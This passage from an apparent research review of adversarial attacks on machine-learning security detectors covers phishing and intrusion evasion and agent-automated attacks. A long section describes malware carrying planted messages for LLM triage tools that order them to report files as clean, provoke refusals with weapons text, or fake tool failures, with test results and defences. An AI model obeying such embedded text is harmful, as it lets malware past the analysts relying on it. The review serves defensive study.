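The defence helped on NSL-KDD, which derives from a network simulation run in 1998. On the newer UNSW-NB15, a basic method that gives each flow the label of its nearest neighbours in the training data outperformed the two-layer system, with or without an attack. The attacks were designed to fool other models, so an attacker who tailored them to the two-layer system might succeed more often.

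In *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) tried to mislead attackers who probe a detector. When their system suspects probing, it adds small random changes to the features before the detector scores them. They report higher accuracy under all three attacks they tested, but the detector caught fewer of the malicious flows.

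| Attack | Accuracy before and after the defence | Malicious flows caught before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet probing | 85.2% → 89.1% | 18% → 3% |
| Transfer from a surrogate | 25.5% → 61.5% | 95% → 42% |
| Search for the detector's threshold | 17% → 90% | 10% → 1% |

Benign flows made up 89.1% of the main test set, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have matched the improved accuracy under quiet probing. A company would be worse protected with this defence than without it, although Ennaji and colleagues present the result as a success because the accuracy rose. The last row is based on only 100 flows.

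Other recent defences are deliberately evaluated against limited attackers. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection* assumes that the attacker knows neither the detector's threshold nor the data used to set it. The study of PANDA reports near-perfect detection of altered traffic with two additional detectors, but the attack it starts from targets the original detector. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an adaptive attacker in most cases and consider testing against one a mandatory part of security research.

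### Unfamiliar attacks and deployed detectors

Sommer and Paxson explained in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why machine learning detectors that succeed in the laboratory rarely succeed on real networks. Machine learning is good at finding activity that resembles its training examples, but security teams also need to find new attacks. Normal traffic varies so much that unusual activity is often harmless, and an alarm that only flags activity as unusual leaves an analyst to work out what happened. Sommer and Paxson also warned that errors have serious consequences.

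Zaro's experiment supports the point about new attacks. The plan was to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for unknown ones, and to leave some families of attack out of the training data only as a check. The check showed that the altered attacks were a poor substitute. The detectors caught over 90% of them, but when tested on families they had never seen, the random forest caught 76.2% of attacks, boosted trees caught 40.2%, and two neural networks caught about a quarter. An attacker may therefore gain more by choosing an unfamiliar attack than by carefully disguising a familiar one.

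False alarms also increased when Zaro trained three of the detectors on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic from the same recordings. Their false positive rates rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. At a million benign flows a day, that would mean 4,000 to 6,000 extra false alarms, even without an attacker interfering.

These experiments are a reason to distrust any vendor that offers benchmark accuracy as proof of security. They do not show how often attacks would evade a deployed product, because the researchers tested their own models on public datasets, without the signatures and other checks a company may also use. A convincing test would send altered attacks across a working network, confirm that they still did damage, and let the attackers adapt each time the detector was fixed.

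## Phishing detectors and the objection that attackers use simpler methods

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. Criminals may have little use for such methods, because sending a different file or a slightly altered web page is easier than studying a model. If so, money spent on robustness would protect companies from attacks that few people attempt. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues make this case in detail in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). The title refers to the gradients that white-box attackers use to choose their changes. The team included staff from Meta and Norton, as well as Fabio Pierazzi, who had helped define what makes an attack on malware detectors realistic.

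The team began by looking for reports of real attacks. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two of them, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The team then asked a security company what its analysts were seeing.

### What the evasive phishing pages had in common

The company ran a commercial phishing detector that classified web pages by their appearance. Several image classifiers checked, for example, whose logo a page showed and whether it had a form to fill in, and together they produced a phishing score. The system blocked or allowed most pages automatically, sent uncertain cases to analysts, and later learned from the analysts' decisions.

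In July 2022 the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages and was unsure about 9,174. Two of the researchers searched these for pages that someone might have altered to fool the detector, and stopped when they had found 100, after checking about 4,600. The other 4,500 or so were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had started using a new logo, so ordinary change confused this detector far more often than evasion did.

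The 100 evasive pages needed little technical skill. Most interfered with the imitated company's name or logo. The name appeared in an unusual style on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, and 20 used cropping. Sixteen pages left out the name and 13 left out the logo, including six that left out both. Many pages combined several tricks. They exposed a weakness in the detector, which is less likely to flag a page as phishing if it cannot identify the company being imitated. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

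Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that phishers use methods that take little effort and are unlikely to involve computing gradients. They conceded that they could not be certain, because nobody can reliably tell from a phishing page how its maker designed it.

Their sample was also limited to pages that the detector was unsure about. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "benign" score and never reached an analyst, so the sample would have missed a skilled attacker's best work. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

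### Getting past more than one model

In many research papers, a spammer sends messages to a single classifier and sees each verdict. Apruzzese and colleagues instead describe a system at Facebook with four layers, of which a classifier that examines content is the last. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second checks whether the account or access permission is genuine, and the third looks for behaviour unlike that of normal users. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the first layer may stop someone who sends hundreds of test messages in a short time. This weakens Hoffman's premise that attackers can test their work repeatedly. However, the description comes from Facebook's own experience and includes no figures on how often spammers get through.

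Two contests give a better idea of how much work an attacker must do when facing a model directly. In one, held in 2021, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Contestants could see each detector's score, and the organisers ranked successful teams by how few queries they had used. Four teams fooled every detector with every page.

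| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 |
| 2 | 343 | 41 |
| 3 | 608 | 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | 42 |

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it makes. The winning team of two made the fewest queries but finished on the last day of the contest, while the third-place contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days. The fourth-place team probably automated most of its queries, so its attack may have taken less human effort than any of the others. The dates are only a rough guide to the work involved, because a team could have spent weeks waiting to see what its rivals did.

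The other contest, in 2020, covered malware. Each detector had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware with a false positive rate of no more than 1%. The winning defence combined signatures with machine learning and watched for attackers who kept testing new versions. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers nevertheless got all 50 of their files past every detector, using a simple method that malware authors already knew. Adding layers to a defence does not guarantee robustness if the same simple change defeats all of them.

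### What researchers study and what attackers pay

Apruzzese and colleagues then reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 89% considered only neural networks and 63% used images, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% tested a machine-learning system in real use, and 27% did not mention costs. The team complained that the papers together left large gaps, including most of the systems that security companies run, though it did not consider the individual papers wrong.

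It made four recommendations. Researchers should describe what the attacker knows and can do for every part of a system, including the software that prepares a file for the model. They should estimate the costs to attackers and defenders, including people's time. Companies and universities should work together, for example by running reward programmes for finding flaws or publishing outlines of real systems. Researchers should release their code, which was available for only 51% of the papers, and colleagues should treat mistakes in it as something to learn from. Scano and colleagues, for example, had the code for the Android attack that Pierazzi had helped to develop, so they could find the attack's faults.

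The recommendation about costs contains the main objection to making robustness a priority. Suppose a phishing campaign earns *g* if it succeeds, and a method of evasion costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. The attacker's expected profit is

*pg* − *c*.

The table assumes that a successful campaign earns $5,000. Simple tricks cost $100 and an attack designed around the model costs $2,500, except in the last row. All the figures are invented.

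| Situation | Expected profit from simple tricks | Expected profit from attacking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tricks work 20% of the time, the model attack 60% | $900 | $500 |
| The defender repairs the detector, and simple tricks work 2% of the time | $0 | $500 |
| Simple tricks still work 20% of the time, but the model attack now costs $500 | $900 | $2,500 |

In the first row, a sensible criminal uses simple tricks even though the more expensive attack works three times as often. A company that hardened its model only against the expensive attack would spend money without affecting this criminal.

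Staff at the security company Sophos made a similar argument in a public exchange in July 2022, which Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, asked why his team should prioritise adversarial attacks when detectors already missed so many attacks that were more common. Besides the calculation, which he said was not the hard part, an attacker needed a tool that could produce many different files with no obvious feature in common. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them widely. Battista Biggio, an academic researcher, replied that the research still showed which designs were unusually fragile, such as networks that read raw bytes.

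Berlin's argument is strongest for mass attacks, where one discovery lets a vendor block thousands of files, and less convincing for a targeted attack that uses a file only once. A vendor's priorities may also differ from its customers'. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of ransomware that gets past a detector. The customer pays the ransom or loses its data, while the contract usually protects the vendor, which may earn money by helping with the recovery. A defence could therefore be worth more to society than to the vendor that would have to build it, which strengthens Hoffman's case for government support.

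### What practitioners report

In 2020 Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, most did not know how to respond to such attacks, and poisoning was their main worry. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) adds that most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. In its own survey of only 12 people, a background in security was associated with greater concern about these attacks, but one in machine learning was not.

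Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever got around one of their AI systems. About 17% said yes, but only five people (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning itself. Three described evasion and two described poisoning. Two of the evasion cases were self-driving cars misreading images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately. However, nearly a third of the descriptions were too vague to classify. Answering a different question, one respondent described users who tested comments on the company's spam and abuse filters and told one another what got through, a first-hand example of Hoffman's claim that attackers learn from one another.

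Practitioners who dismissed evasion mostly said that outsiders could not reach the data their models examined, or that nobody would bother. They may often be right. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), based on a survey of 271 practitioners, suggests that concern is low because companies give outsiders little access to their models. That reasoning does not apply to spam filters and phishing detectors, which have to examine whatever strangers send.

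More recent surveys show greater concern. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked in security operations at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviews were about language models. The researchers had left specific attacks off their list of risks, but many participants brought them up, including data poisoning and prompt injection, in which someone plants text that a language model reads and treats as an instruction. One participant wanted a plan for responding to attacks on language models. The interviews provide opinions about risk rather than records of attacks, and all the participants had used language models before.

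*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports a much larger survey, published in July 2026 by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The survey had 536 responses from security and IT staff, and 57 senior security leaders answered a separate set of questions. In the main survey, 42% of respondents said they had observed or experienced "adversarial attacks on AI models".

That figure does not show that such attacks have become 12 times as common since Grosse and colleagues found 3.6%. They asked people to describe what happened and then checked whether it was an attack on machine learning, while SANS gave respondents a list to tick. The SANS report does not define this category, which could include someone tricking a customer-service chatbot. The category also appeared in a question about attacks that use AI, rather than attacks on AI. SANS Institute (2026) lists 14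 sponsors of the survey, including Google, Microsoft and several security vendors. The result justifies further investigation, but it does not show how often attackers evade detectors.

### Simple tricks still exploit a model

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that phishers try to evade image classifiers and have some success. A phisher who blurs a logo is carrying out a simple evasion attack, and the Cylance bypass was also simple. If simple changes are enough to evade detectors, the detectors need to be more robust.

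The objection applies more strongly to research on defending against tiny changes to an image. Such a defence may do little against a cropped logo, because cropping changes thousands of pixels at once. Adversarial training on pictures of programs failed to protect Li and colleagues' malware detector in a similar way. Researchers who want to help a phishing team should therefore begin with the pages that fooled its detector. Apruzzese and colleagues published their 100 examples partly for this purpose.

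A lack of reports is also weak evidence that attacks are rare. Successful evasion raises no alarm, so a victim may discover a break-in without learning that the attacker disguised a file to fool the detector. In Bromiley's survey, only 25% of respondents tracked the share of real threats that their AI tools caught. The others would struggle to notice a gradual rise in evasion. Companies have little reason to publish their failures. Apruzzese and colleagues accept part of this point and call for better methods of investigating incidents.

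The possibility of undetected attacks cannot justify spending by itself, though, because the same argument would support spending on any threat that nobody has seen. The case for spending is stronger where defenders have caught attackers adapting to models. Spammers were doing this by 2004, and Microsoft reported in 2019 that criminals were adding benign features to malware.

Another reply is that attackers will turn to the model once their other options stop working, as in the second row of the cost table. The 2021 contest is a small example. The winning team said it had planned to copy the detectors but changed its mind because copying takes many queries, which the rules penalised. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt the team's account of when this happened, but agree that it might well have copied the detectors if it had not been able to see its rivals' scores. The contestants chose their methods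 according to how heavily the rules penalised each one. If easier methods stopped working, criminals could find attacks like the one on Gmail's file-type model worthwhile.

Simple tricks still caused problems for the phishing detector in July 2022, so phishers had no need to try anything more sophisticated. A practical defender might argue that the company could therefore repair those weaknesses first and harden the model later. Waiting is sensible when a vendor can fix a flaw in days, but it is riskier when the repair requires a new model design or new training data, which can take much longer to produce. The right time to start hardening the model also depends on how quickly sophisticated attacks are becoming easier to carry out.

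### Whether AI agents have made such attacks cheaper

Defeating a published defence used to require a specialist who could read the paper, get the code running and design an attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this. It includes 51 working implementations of defences for image classifiers, taken from 46 papers. For each defence, an agent received a description and the code, and had to alter images so that the protected classifier would misclassify them. The benchmark also includes 24 defences rewritten for a training course to be easy to understand.

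The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* gives the share of defences that the agents broke.

| Attacker | Course exercises | Researchers' own code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The newer model was barely better at the exercises but broke more than twice as many of the real defences. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results probably underestimate what agents can do now. However, they may overestimate how well the skill carries over to security products. The agents had the complete code, which an attacker rarely has for a commercial detector, and an altered image does not have to run, as an altered program does. Researchers had already published attacks that broke some of the defences, although Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the relevant paper did not help it much.

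Agents can also invent methods of attack. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeatedly propose, test and improve ways of attacking language models. One target was a kind of detector, an open model that screens requests for harmful content. The agent's best method succeeded up to 40% of the time on requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with 10% or less for existing methods. Overall, the agents' methods outperformed more than 30 earlier ones. These were white-box attacks, which require access to a model's internals, so a model kept private would be harder to attack this way.

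Results against defences for AI agents are more mixed. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to adapt prompt injections to each defence, with few queries. Some of the ten defences it tested still gave protection, especially those that changed the design of the whole system instead of adding a filter or a warning to the model. *APEX* (October 2026) reported that the same automated attacker did little better than unadapted attacks against one recent model. This is only one combination of attack and model, but it shows that automation does not always make an attack stronger.

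None of these experiments attacked a deployed malware or phishing detector, and Bromiley's survey does not show how many of the reported attacks on models involved agents. But the experiments show that agents can now do some of the expert work of breaking a defence when they have its code. Someone attacking a real product must still deal with hidden models, several layers of defence and slow feedback. For example, the phishers in Apruzzese and colleagues' study could find out whether the detector had flagged their page only by subscribing to the product and waiting for the page to appear on a blocklist.

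Agents may also reduce the cost that Berlin considered most important, that of building a tool that produces varied attacks. This is largely programming, which agents do well, but these studies did not measure the saving. AI makes simple attacks cheaper too, and 44% of Bromiley's respondents had seen phishing messages written by AI. But in the cost table, cutting the cost of each method by 80% would add $2,000 to the expected profit from the model attack, whose cost would fall from $2,500 to $500, and $80 to the profit from simple tricks, whose cost would fall from $100 to $20.

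Defenders benefit from the same fall in cost. A vendor that cannot afford a team of specialists can have an agent attack its detector before each release. *Claudini* proposes automated attacks of this kind as the minimum test for any new defence. The test would be most useful if it also included the blurred logos and missing names that phishers already use.

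## Malware that addresses the language models examining it

Some malware authors now use a form of prompt injection, writing messages into their files for the language models that may examine them. The method needs no gradients, surrogate models or test queries, so it fits Apruzzese and colleagues' view that attackers prefer simple tricks. Researchers have found dozens of real examples since January 2025, including some from groups aligned with Russia and North Korea, but they have much less evidence that the messages work.

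### How language models came to examine malware

Analysts often have only a program's compiled version, and working out what the program does from that is slow and repetitive. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes how language models took on part of this work. Developers first built tools around small, specialized models. Later tools could read a program's reconstructed code and sometimes explain it within seconds. By mid-2025, analysts were connecting general models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, directly to their analysis software, and some let the model run commands on a computer.

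Large services use language models too. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites VirusTotal, which offers written summaries of what a piece of code does, and Microsoft Defender, which includes AI analysis of files. Cloudflare runs small programs called Workers for its customers and uses models to look for abusive ones. It is unclear how heavily security teams rely on such tools.

A whole program is usually too long for a model to read, so software extracts parts of it. These may include readable text, the system functions the program uses, and details such as its version number and its maker's name. The software then asks the model whether the program is malicious, based on these parts. Malware authors can change much of this material without changing what the program does.

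### Why a model can mistake a file for an instruction

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of text. In a triage system, that sequence is roughly

the analyst's instructions + the contents of the file,

and the model works out its answer from all of it. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, explains that if the file contains a sentence resembling an instruction, a model that does not strictly separate the two parts may obey it. The security company ESET considers this a weakness in the design of today's language models, which have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

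The toy spam filter cannot make this mistake, because the words in a message can change the message's score but not the filter's weights or threshold. A language model takes its task from text, so text in a file can change the task as well as the evidence. Choi and colleagues note that recent models increasingly ignore crude commands in untrusted text, but this is learned behaviour and is not guaranteed in every case.

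Check Point Research was worried that a planted instruction could cause a wrong verdict and, if the model had permission to run commands, affect the analyst's own computer. ESET adds that a model may call other tools, for example to unpack a file, and that attackers could hijack some of those calls to deliver malware.

### The cases in order

The earliest known example is FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Fetterman, of the security research group Cisco Talos, reports that its author used a comment at the top (a note that has no effect when the script runs) to tell AI systems that the script was harmless and to give a false account of its purpose. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four attackers.

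Check Point Research published the first public report of the technique in June 2025. An anonymous user in the Netherlands had uploaded a Windows program named Skynet to VirusTotal earlier that month. The program looked unfinished because it set up resources it never used and displayed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere. It contained a crude order to forget all earlier instructions and report that there was no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to o3 and GPT-4.1, and both models ignored the order and continued the analysis. The researchers could only guess why the author had included it, but they expected more and better attempts.

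In March 2026 Cloudflare found a more extreme example among its customers' Workers scripts. Some users were trying to route other internet traffic through the platform, and one of their scripts repeated notices to AI systems over thousands of lines, in several languages.

The Hades campaign followed in June. Attackers had added malicious code to Python packages on PyPI, many of them tools for biology research, to steal developers' passwords and spread to other computers. The Hacker News (2026) reported 37 malicious files across 19 packages in the first wave, and StepSecurity (2026) lists 29 affected packages. The malicious file began with an instruction for any language model to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* quotes an analysis by the security company Socket, which also found fake system instructions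 and text about nuclear and biological weapons at the start of the file. Socket thought the aim was to make a model refuse to analyse the file or reach a verdict too early.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that steals passwords and browser data and lets an attacker control the computer. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May. The malware contained 38 false system messages, totalling about 3.5 kilobytes of text, that reported problems such as expired access, a full disk and a lack of memory. The messages imitated the format that a triage system might use for its own prompts, so that a model might treat its session as broken and stop work. SentinelLABS has high confidence that the program belongs to a group of Mac malware aligned with North Korea.

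ESET found the next case, which it named GuardBreaker, in an attack on a target in Ukraine by UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia. According to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 31 August 2026), the group has previously passed its victims on to Sandworm, hackers linked to Russian military intelligence. A comment in the attackers' script asked for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET believes the group hoped that a model would refuse the request and never reach the code that installed further malware.

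These cases answer part of the objection in the previous section. Capable attackers do try to fool the models that defenders use, and at least one has done so in a real operation. But the attackers may not have expected much success. Adding a comment takes so little effort that even a tiny chance of success makes it worthwhile. The main risk is that the comment itself helps defenders detect the file.

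### Four aims and the evidence for each

The messages differ in what they are meant to make the model do.

| Aim | Cases | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| A false verdict | FRUITSHELL, Skynet, the Cloudflare scripts, Hades | Skynet failed against two models, but similar texts misled some models in tests |
| A refusal | Hades, GuardBreaker | None published for these files |
| Apparent tool failure | Gaslight | None published |
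| Exhausted context | An npm package | None for this package, but models often miss malicious code in very large files |

The last row refers to the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. ESET describes a package on npm, the public repository for JavaScript, whose author put tens of thousands of copies of one short phrase before the malicious code. A system that cut the file off at the limit might never show the model that code.

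An attack that causes a refusal or an apparent tool failure can work without the model classifying the file as safe, but only if the surrounding system lets the file through, or fails to follow up on it, when the model gives no answer. Whether GuardBreaker could succeed therefore depends as much on the target's software as on the model. Neither ESET nor SentinelLABS reports testing the messages it found. StepSecurity warns that Hades could mislead scanners that pass raw text to a model, but it doesn't report a test either.

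### Cloudflare's test of seven models

After finding the notices in customers' scripts, Cloudflare measured how well such messages work. Its *Adversarial deception* (April 2026) describes two experiments. The first used 2,700 calls to language models and showed them only short extracts, with the notices in one block at the top. Most of the cheaper models became more suspicious, which suggested that the notices were counterproductive.

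The second experiment was more realistic. The researchers took 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive, scattered varying numbers of false safety notices through each, and asked seven models whether the script was malicious. They made 18,400 calls, or about 26 for each combination of script and model. The models included both fast, cheap ones and their makers' leading products.

| Scripts | Share detected, averaged over the models |
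|---|---|
| Without notices | 67.3% |
| Notices make up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Notices make up more than 25% of the file | 99% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few notices can nudge a model towards judging a malicious script benign, while a large number reveal the attack. This is plausible, but script size may explain much of the pattern. With or without notices, the models detected nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes and only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes.

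The share of a file taken up by notices depends on the length of the script. Suppose an attacker adds 20 notices of 200 bytes each, or 4 kilobytes in total.

| Original script | Notices as a share of the altered file | Detection that Cloudflare found at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes | 28.6% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 kilobytes | 3.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 3,000 kilobytes | 0.1% | About 12–18% |

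The files in which notices make up less than 1% of the content must include many of the longest scripts, which the models usually missed anyway. Those with more than 25% are mostly short scripts, which the models nearly always caught. A fair test would compare scripts of the same size with and without notices. Cloudflare mentions one such comparison, where adding 20 notices to scripts in one size group raised detection by 4.9 percentage points.

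The best evidence that the notices can work comes from one of the cheaper models, which detected 90% of the scripts when they had no notices and 67% when each had 20. The scripts were otherwise the same, so their size cannot explain the drop. At 1,000 notices, most models' detection rates rose again, and another of the cheaper models detected 91% of the scripts. Small numbers of notices had little effect on one leading model, but its detection rate rose from 67% to 76% at 1,000. Writing the notices in Russian raised the share of scripts that one model flagged by 14 percentage points.

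The experiment included no harmless scripts, so it did not measure how often the models raise false alarms. A model that called every script malicious would have scored perfectly. The 99% figure also excludes responses that did not follow the required format. With 1,000 or more notices, two of the leading models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer, which could stop an automated system from blocking the script.

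Cloudflare considers the effect of file size its most important finding. Malicious code in the large scripts sat among thousands of lines of ordinary library code. The researchers had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit the models' limits, which may have removed some of the malicious code. But Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code when the whole script fitted. For an attacker, padding a file with harmless code may therefore work better than any message to the model, much as it did against Cylance.

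### Talos's collection of 84 samples

Cisco Talos finds such malware with CAIRN, which Fetterman's *Introducing CAIRN* (2026) describes as a research toolkit for hunting, classifying and tracking malware that uses AI. By July 2026 Talos had 84 samples that contained messages to language models, the oldest from January 2025. They belonged to four malware families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

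In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, and a typical message would do worse. Fetterman says messages of this kind are easy to add but inconsistent in their effect. The tests did not measure attacks on companies, and the rate for a particular product would depend on its model, its instructions and how it presents a file to the model.

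The collection also does not show how common these messages are. CAIRN searches for natural-language text of this kind, so it is more likely to find an obvious command than a message disguised as ordinary documentation. Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect the messages, because a model can read them only if they are in plain text. This is true of commands such as the one in Skynet, but a message that looks like a legitimate developer's writing could be in plain text and still go unnoticed.

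### A false explanation instead of a command

Choi and colleagues at the South Korean company 78ResearchLab tested messages of this less obvious kind. Of 50 malicious Windows programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified 35 as malicious. Adding direct commands to these 35 changed none of the verdicts to benign. The researchers then added a false but coherent explanation of why a legitimate program would behave as the malware did, and Gemini called 30 of the 35 benign.

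The model examined the suspicious features as instructed but accepted an innocent explanation for them. The attack therefore works partly like the older technique of padding spam with harmless content to outweigh the suspicious content, and teaching a model to ignore commands in a file does not address that technique.

Two newer models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, were more resistant. They never labelled the altered programs benign, but they often gave a verdict milder than "malicious".

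| Model | Altered Windows malware called benign | Altered Windows malware called anything other than malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 42.9% |

The last column may exaggerate the effect on GPT and Claude. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs based on Gemini's verdicts, so the other two models may have rated some of them as merely suspicious before the attack. Milder verdicts could still help an attacker if analysts examine the most serious alarms first.

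The attack was weaker on 40 malicious Linux programs, many of which resembled malware for internet-connected devices. Gemini called 16 of them benign, while GPT gave a milder verdict on one and Claude on three. Choi and colleagues think the false explanation suited these programs less well. They assumed the malware still worked because they had not changed its executable code, but they did not run any of the altered files to check.

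### Treating the file's text as evidence

Fetterman and SentinelLABS both advise treating everything in a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. The simplest way is to mark where the file begins and ends and tell the model not to obey anything in between. Gaslight shows a weakness in this method because it contains imitations of the kind of markers that triage systems use. A system could choose a new random marker for each file, which a malware author couldn't copy in advance, but the file's contents might still influence the model.

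Choi and colleagues measured how much it helped to warn Gemini that an attacker controlled the file's text and that any claims in it needed checking. The warning did not mention the false explanation used in the attack.

| Verdicts on 35 altered malicious programs | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 29 (82.9%) | 15 (42.9%) |
| Suspicious or unknown | 2 (5.7%) | 7 (20.0%) |
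| Malicious | 4 (11.4%) | 13 (37.1%) |

The warning roughly halved the number of benign verdicts, but the attack still worked for more than two-fifths of the programs. The comparison used only malware, so it does not show whether the warning made the model more likely to flag legitimate programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

Choi and colleagues recommend that ordinary software check a file's claims before passing them to the model. If a file names a well-known company as its maker, for example, the software can examine the digital signature and compare the file's size and version number with those of the company's real products. It then reports whether it has confirmed the claim, found evidence against it or been unable to check it, so the model doesn't have to rely on how convincing the claim sounds. The researchers did not test this defence, and it would leave some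 gaps because small developers often don't sign their programs and, as Microsoft found, criminals sometimes obtain trusted signatures.

A stricter rule would allow text in a file to count against the file but never in its favour, as in a monotone classifier. Designers can build this rule into a classifier's arithmetic and prove that it holds, but they can only instruct a language model to follow it.

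### Removing comments

Cloudflare recommends deleting comments from a script before a model reads it. Deleting them is easy to automate and cannot hide anything the script does, because comments are not executed. It would have removed the messages in FRUITSHELL, Hades, GuardBreaker and the Cloudflare scripts.

Removing comments does not work against Skynet or Gaslight, compiled programs that store their messages as data. Deleting all the readable text from a compiled program would remove useful evidence, such as the addresses it contacts. Even in a script, an author can put a message in variable names or in text that the script appears to use. Cloudflare therefore also suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones. It calls removing comments highly effective but reports no test of it.

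Deleting a comment also discards a clue that the file may be malicious, since few legitimate developers tell AI systems that there is no need to analyse their code. A system can search for such messages first, record what it finds and then remove them. But the search would produce false alarms, because harmless software increasingly includes instructions for AI models. Suppose that 5% of malicious files and 0.1% of benign ones contain text that triggers the search. At the imaginary company with a million files a day, the search would flag 50 malicious files and 999 benign ones, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real. Such a message is therefore better used as one piece of evidence among several.

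Very large files also remain a problem after comments are removed. Cloudflare recommends that systems concentrate on the program's main logic and skip standard library code. Attackers could then hide malicious code in what looks like a library, so a system should confirm that the library matches its published version before skipping it.

### When the model gives no answer

ESET says that companies need to know what happens when a model refuses or cannot finish, and that a missing answer should trigger further checks. The calculation is the same as for Gmail's misrouted files, except that here the system can identify the files that need another check.

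The table assumes that the model catches 95% of the malware it gives a verdict on and that the second check catches 90% of the malware it receives. All the rates are invented.

| Malicious files without a usable answer | Detected if the system lets them through | Detected with a second check |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 92.5% |

If there is a second check, an attacker gains very little by provoking a refusal. Companies can add this check without waiting for new research because it does not require making the model harder to fool.

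The main limitation is the extra work. If the model failed to answer on only 0.5% of a million ordinary files a day, the second check would have to handle 5,000 of them. That is practical only if a program, rather than a person, does the checking. Attackers could add to the load by submitting harmless files designed to provoke refusals. Blocking every unanswered file would avoid the work, but customers could no longer use legitimate software that triggered a refusal.

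### Keeping other detectors in place

ESET advises companies never to rely on a single language model to decide that code is safe. Using several models should help when their weaknesses differ. If an attack fooled each of three models 35% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, it would fool all three only 4.3% of the time. In practice their mistakes are likely to overlap, but Choi and colleagues' results show that models can differ widely. Gemini returned 30 benign verdicts on 35 programs, while GPT and Claude returned none on the same programs.

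Using more models also produces more false alarms if any one of them can flag a file. The language model in *Trident* wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless files on its own. Three models with that error rate would together wrongly flag about 24% if their mistakes were independent. A company could reduce false alarms by using the language models only on files that were already flagged by detectors that need less computing power, but the language models would then never check malware that those detectors missed.

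Commands written into a file have no effect on detectors that do not interpret language. For example, a program that monitors what a file does when it runs will record the same behaviour whatever comments the file contains. According to SC Media, Socket said that conventional methods still work against Hades and that its messages threaten only systems that put a language model first. Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, told Markovic that some other layers of detection may also be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

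Conventional scanners may also miss malware that the language model misses. On 23 June, a month after someone uploaded Gaslight to VirusTotal, none of the products there that scan files without running them had flagged it. Apple's built-in protection recognised the file, but only by a fingerprint of that exact copy, which would not match an altered version. Gaslight's messages to AI systems did not cause these failures, since such scanners do not process the messages as language.

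The same change to a file can also weaken two layers of defence for different reasons. Microsoft's Windows Defender detected 39 of Choi and colleagues' 50 Windows programs, but missed 10 of those 39 after the researchers altered them. Defender was not following the false explanation. The researchers think the added material disturbed the patterns it relied on. A company that tested its language model and its antivirus software separately, with different altered files, would not learn how many files get past both.

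## The research agendas that have been proposed

Testing a language model and an antivirus product on the same altered files requires shared test data, an agreed measure of success and funding. Researchers and officials have been asking for all three since 2019. Most of their proposals cover AI systems of every kind, and only a small part concerns detectors.

### Two American workshops in 2019

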